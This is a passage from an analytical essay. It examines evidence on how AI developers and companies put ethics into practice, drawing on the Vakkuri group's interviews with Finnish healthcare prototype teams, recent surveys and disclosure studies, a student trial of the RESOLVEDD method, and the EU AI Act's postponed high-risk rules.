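Managers also reported a good deal of formal activity. Of about 60 who answered, 60 percent said their company had ethics guidelines for AI development, the same share said it trained employees in AI ethics, and 52 percent said it regularly audited its systems for ethical compliance. Nearly two-thirds held the development team responsible for following the principles, and an equal number named upper management. The survey did not list users as an option. At least one manager still held the older attitude, explaining that the company builds what the client asks for and that "we cannot control the end usage".

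The 68 percent who always or often consider ethics can't be compared directly with the six people who said no in 2019, because the questions differ too much. The interviewers asked whether and how an organisation's practices took ethics into account. Baldwin and colleagues asked individuals how often they considered ethical principles, in a survey that also had them rate a list of those principles. A person can consider fairness every day at a company that has no procedure for it. About two-thirds of the survey participants came through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest came through online forums. The researchers left ethics out of the invitation to reduce bias, but they acknowledge that people may still have given answers that made them look good. Awareness has very likely risen since 2019, but it is not known by how much.

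The survey is also relevant to the dispute about regulation. European participants were as familiar as North Americans with data protection and privacy, which European law regulates closely. Europeans were less familiar with the other principles, although the overall difference between regions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This pattern is what we would expect if rules draw attention to the subjects they cover but do little to raise awareness of others.

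Public company records give a much bleaker picture. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, uses 2025 data on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 44 percent published an AI strategy, but only 13 percent said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. (The report also gives this second figure as 28.7 percent at one point, but the surrounding text fits 13.) About 12 percent reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. Only 15 percent said they could trace the ethical impacts of their systems to a responsible person or organisation, and fewer than 3 percent reported a formal register of their AI models.

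These numbers measure what companies disclose. A language model searched annual reports, policies and websites for explicit statements, analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the results. A company that audits its AI carefully but publishes nothing about it could look the same as one that does no audits. Fowler (2026), who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72 percent of companies conduct no AI impact assessment, but the underlying report says only that they do not report one.

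The sample is also weighted towards companies with a high market value and many employees, and it includes many that use AI without developing it. Small firms like the healthcare and process-industry companies in the 2019 case studies are largely missing. In the sample, 16 percent of the largest companies reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 percent of the smallest, so the situation among small firms in general may well be worse.

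The two recent sources differ most on ethics committees. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 55 percent of managers said their company had set one up, while Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that fewer than 4 percent of companies claimed to have one. Different samples explain part of the gap. Managers who volunteer for a survey may also overstate what their company does, and companies may not publicise their internal committees. The true share is probably between the two figures.

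## Three healthcare prototypes

For the healthcare study, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed eight people from the teams building three Finnish prototypes. A data analyst, a consultant and a project coordinator worked on a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation. Two developers and a project manager worked on a diagnostic aid that uses speech recognition, and two developers worked on an indoor navigation tool. At least five of the eight were juniors.

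The group chose healthcare because they expected ethics to get more attention there. Medicine has its own ethical tradition, the law treats patient data as sensitive, and Finland regulates its tax-funded health system closely. Developers who neglect ethics even there probably neglect it elsewhere too. But only the diagnostic aid comes close to clinical work, and the indoor navigation tool could just as well be used in a shopping centre.

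In the 2020 version, Vakkuri and colleagues describe the projects as "startup-like". The teams had little time and few resources, and they were experimenting with prototypes rather than finishing products. The researchers consider the projects representative of current AI development, arguing that much of it happens in startups. Their source is a Forbes list of promising American AI companies, which is weak evidence of where most developers work.

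### "It is just a prototype"

When asked about responsibility, the interviewees mostly talked about getting the project done. The project manager on the diagnostic aid mentioned reporting and keeping to the schedule. A developer on the navigation tool didn't understand what responsibility had to do with product development, and added, "We developers are all responsible." The researchers concluded that developers feel most responsible for ordinary software problems.

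Ethical concerns came up later in the interviews, but the respondents did not think they mattered yet. "It is just a prototype," said the other navigation developer. The data analyst called the marginalisation tool an experiment to show what was possible, which "doesn't really have any responsibility issues in it". According to the 2020 version, several respondents gave this as their reason for not actively considering ethics.

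This excuse has some merit. Vakkuri and his colleagues report in the preprint that whenever the teams tested their systems, they either told users that the product was an unfinished prototype or ran the test in a controlled environment. But the researchers argue that prototypes influence the final product, and that some early decisions, such as how a system learns, are hard to undo later. So the excuse is weak for the choice of algorithm or training data, but stronger for a plan for handling misuse, which a team can still write after the prototype stage.

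None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect people. The diagnostic aid could influence the diagnosis of memory illnesses, and people could take its test without supervision. Its developers thought it was enough to stress that the system only advises doctors. This disclaimer seems a poor safeguard for someone who takes the test alone and worries about how it went.

The group says that respondents considered only physical harm relevant, but the data analyst had noticed a social harm and judged it minor. The analyst could imagine the marginalisation tool distorting the distribution of funds in a region or leading a school to take useless action, but said that "no one is going to die because of it". A method for finding harms would not have changed that judgement, although a conversation with the people affected might have.

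### One transparent system out of three

The marginalisation team developed some of its algorithms itself and understood the rest in depth. Its coordinator said the team could show which factors affected each part of the model. The other two teams built on existing AI components that they did not fully understand, so their systems were partly black boxes even to them.

The preprint concludes from this contrast that mathematical skill helps teams avoid black boxes. That is plausible, but the marginalisation team also had business reasons for making its system transparent and did not depend on someone else's AI. Three projects are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Skill also has its limits, as the vehicle company in the five-company study found with its neural network. The 2020 version drops mathematical skill from the numbered conclusion but still stresses its importance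 in the text.

All three teams did better at keeping track of their own work. They had formal ways of making decisions, documented their code and used version control, which records who changed what and when. Two teams also said they were small enough to keep track of one another informally. The group sees these habits as a foundation for future ethics methods, which is sensible because developers already have them. But version control doesn't necessarily record why someone made a change, and informal knowledge is lost when people leave.

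### Errors, misuse and surprises

Developers took error handling more seriously than any other part of accountability. The data analyst said, "I aim to make error free software", and respondents could name the practices they used to prevent errors. However, they mostly meant errors in the code. They considered a system error-free if the programming environment showed no red lines, but that check cannot detect a wrong diagnosis.

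The consultant on the marginalisation tool said that because algorithms did the calculations, "it doesn't really make mistakes". A statistical tool can calculate correctly and still flag the wrong people. This was also the team with the transparent system, so understanding an algorithm evidently doesn't guarantee a team will worry about its results.

No team had actively considered misuse or had a plan for unexpected behaviour in use, for example after the system had learned from new data. Only one respondent, a navigation developer, acknowledged the possibility of unexpected behaviour, saying that the team let end users test the tool and told them it was still in development. The diagnostic team did monitor errors in use, but the group overlooks this in its discussion, saying that none of the companies took any measures against misuse, errors in operation or unexpected behaviour.

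### Eleven conclusions, then four, then nine

The June 2019 preprint has 11 numbered conclusions. The group cut these to four for the short PROFES paper, then published nine in 2020. The two longer lists compare as follows.

| | June 2019 preprint | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers feel most responsible for software problems | Same, with bugs and project goals as examples |
| 2 | Developers have ethical concerns but do little about them | Same, but "on a personal level" |
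| 3 | People discuss developers' responsibility too little | Developers' responsibility is unclear |
| 4 | Black boxes are a typical problem, which mathematical skill can help avoid | Black boxes are a typical problem |
| 5 | Developers recognise transparency as a goal but don't formally pursue it | Same |
| 6 | Existing practices make development more transparent | Same, with code documentation and code review as examples |
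| 7 | Developers feel accountable for errors and have the means to handle them | Same |
| 8 | Developers take no action against misuse or errors in use | Developers consider misuse and errors only during development, not for later use |
| 9 | Developers have no plans for unexpected behaviour | Same, with machine learning and new uses as possible causes |
| 10 | Some practices support ethics even when nobody is considering ethics | Unnumbered takeaway |
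| 11 | Developers speculate about social and ethical effects but lack the means to address them | Unnumbered takeaway |

The group removed less than it appears from the numbers, because the last two conclusions remain in the closing section of the 2020 version. Some of the new wording fits the evidence less well. Conclusion 8 now implies that teams considered misuse during development, while the text says that no project had actively considered it. Conclusion 6 mentions code review, but the evidence given for that conclusion does not.

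The abstract of the 2020 version makes the strongest claim, that the cases underline "the complete ignorance of ethical consideration in AI endeavors". Judging by the paper's title, "ignorance" probably means that the teams ignored ethics, not that they knew nothing about it. Even so, "complete" is too strong, because the teams documented their decisions, worried about patient data and worked to prevent errors.

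The group also labels several conclusions, including those on black boxes and transparency, as contradicting existing literature. But the claim in that literature is that developers *should* make AI systems transparent, and finding that they don't does not contradict it.

### Missing methods or missing requirements?

The group's main explanation is that developers fail to act on ethical concerns partly because they lack methods and tools. The interviews give only limited support for this.

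The study asked how projects take ethics into account when they do not formally consider it, so the absence of a formal method was more a starting condition than a finding. Nothing in the published interviews shows a team looking for an ethics method and failing to find one.

Missing requirements explain the differences between the projects at least as well as missing methods do. The marginalisation team had a business reason to make its system transparent, and did so. Transparency was not a formal requirement for the diagnostic aid and got no resources. Missing methods are an even weaker explanation for the lack of attention to data security. Plenty of security methods existed in 2019 and the law required protection of personal data, yet a developer on the diagnostic aid said the team had not paid much attention to security so far. A legal requirement may therefore have little effect until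 someone enforces it or the product nears release.

In the 2020 version, the group adds that respondents seemed to recognise many of the potential harms only after the interviewers asked about them directly. They take this as a sign that developers lack tools for ethical analysis. This observation also weakens what they call a novel finding, that developers have ethical concerns at all, because a concern someone raises only when asked may not be a strong one. But it is probably the study's best evidence for tools. If a few questions from an interviewer made people think of harms, a checklist with the same questions might do so too.

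The group presents methods as only part of the answer. The preprint says that concerns also go unaddressed for business reasons, because ethics is not a formal requirement. The group expects laws to force organisations to deal with ethics, which would create demand for methods. It also suggests that a good method could give developers new concerns.

To defend the small number of projects, the group cites the management researcher Kathleen Eisenhardt in support of case studies on new topics, and argues that three cases are more convincing than one. They acknowledge that the results may not generalise. The defence is fair for a study meant to discover what kinds of problems exist, but it does not help much in deciding between two causes that were both present in the same projects.

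Later research mostly locates the obstacles to ethics work in organisations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who work on AI ethics in technology companies, found that they had to rely on personal influence because their employers put products and performance metrics first. The companies had ethics policies and staff, but not enough support from leadership to carry the policies out. Kemell and Vakkuri (2024) note that companies also struggle to estimate what ethics work would cost, because so little is known about how to do it. Better-tested methods could make those estimates easier.

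*Bridging the gap* (2025) combined interviews with managers and a survey of AI developers. In the survey, developers' confidence in their own abilities and what they thought others expected of them both affected whether they developed AI ethically. A method might improve their confidence, but the expectations depend more on managers, and the paper recommends that managers translate principles into rules. The two explanations may well both be right, but a company that supplies only a tool is likely to be disappointed.

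### A method that students had to use

Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), two members of the group, tested what happens when developers do have a method. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, they had five student teams use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure from business ethics for working through a decision and justifying it. Its inventors designed it for students with no background in philosophy, and it doesn't impose a particular ethical theory. A biology teacher who had tried it in class found it time-consuming and complained that it gave users no indication of whether they had succeeded.

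The teams, each with four or five bachelor's students, took a 10-week course at the University of Jyväskylä. They had to design and prototype a futuristic product using a technology from a list, which included augmented reality. They also had to use RESOLVEDD, and received two lectures on it, written instructions and regular sessions with the teachers. At the end, they presented a poster on their ethical issues and solutions. Vakkuri and Kemell then interviewed each team as a group.

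The students disliked RESOLVEDD. One team called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something. The same team said they got much more out of discussing ethical issues among themselves, and then forced the results into RESOLVEDD to meet the requirement. None of the teams thought that considering ethics had been crucial to their success, and none wanted to keep using the method.

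The requirement still led the teams to record their decisions and reasons in writing and to discuss issues such as misuse and job losses. To prevent misuse, one team decided to register its product's owners biometrically so that nobody else could use it. But the method did little to clarify who would be accountable for the products. Some teams argued, much as the healthcare developers had, that they were not accountable because these were only concepts and prototypes.

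Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible, even when they are required to use it. The trial can't establish this, because every team had the tool and had to use it. The researchers leave open whether another method would have worked equally well. For example, a team that had to discuss ethics for an hour a week might have done just as well.

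They also conclude that commitment to the method ends when the outside pressure ends. That fits the students' attitude, but nobody followed them into another project, and students are not under commercial pressure. Vakkuri and Kemell defend using students by citing a study by Höst and colleagues that found only minor differences between students and professionals. But the participants in that study judged what affects a project's lead time, which is rather different from raising an ethical objection at work.

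The trial gives slight support to the argument for requirements over methods. The students did the ethical work because the course required it, and did most of their thinking in ordinary conversation. Vakkuri and Kemell similarly suggest that someone like a product manager may have to introduce ethics methods into a company, just as many managers switched their teams to agile development whether or not the developers liked it.

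### Who does the work, and what the law requires

The navigation developer said that all developers are responsible, but that makes it easy for nobody to do the work. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of ’who?’*, published online in December 2025, addresses this problem. It draws on interviews with managers and developers at three companies that approached AI ethics in different ways. Respondents also described how they thought their organisations should divide the work. From these interviews, the study develops a framework of four general ways to assign roles and responsibilities. It describes the subject as still underexplored. Interviews at three companies can't establish which arrangement works best.

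The preprint's prediction about law is now partly testable. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and regulates AI systems by risk. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment kept the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight for the listed uses.

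The diagnostic aid would probably count as high-risk under these rules, because the product laws named in the 2024 text include those on medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, which might cover the marginalisation tool if an authority used it to decide who gets help. The navigation tool would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

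Calling a system "just a prototype" would also have some legal force. The EU's 2024 AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The healthcare teams were developing their prototypes with real customers and trying them out in practice, so the exemption might not have protected them for long.

Law has created demand for methods, as the group expected, but the methods have been slow to arrive. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to show that high-risk systems comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and this delay is one of the amendment's stated reasons for postponing the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly bought time. One standard, on quality management,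 came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.
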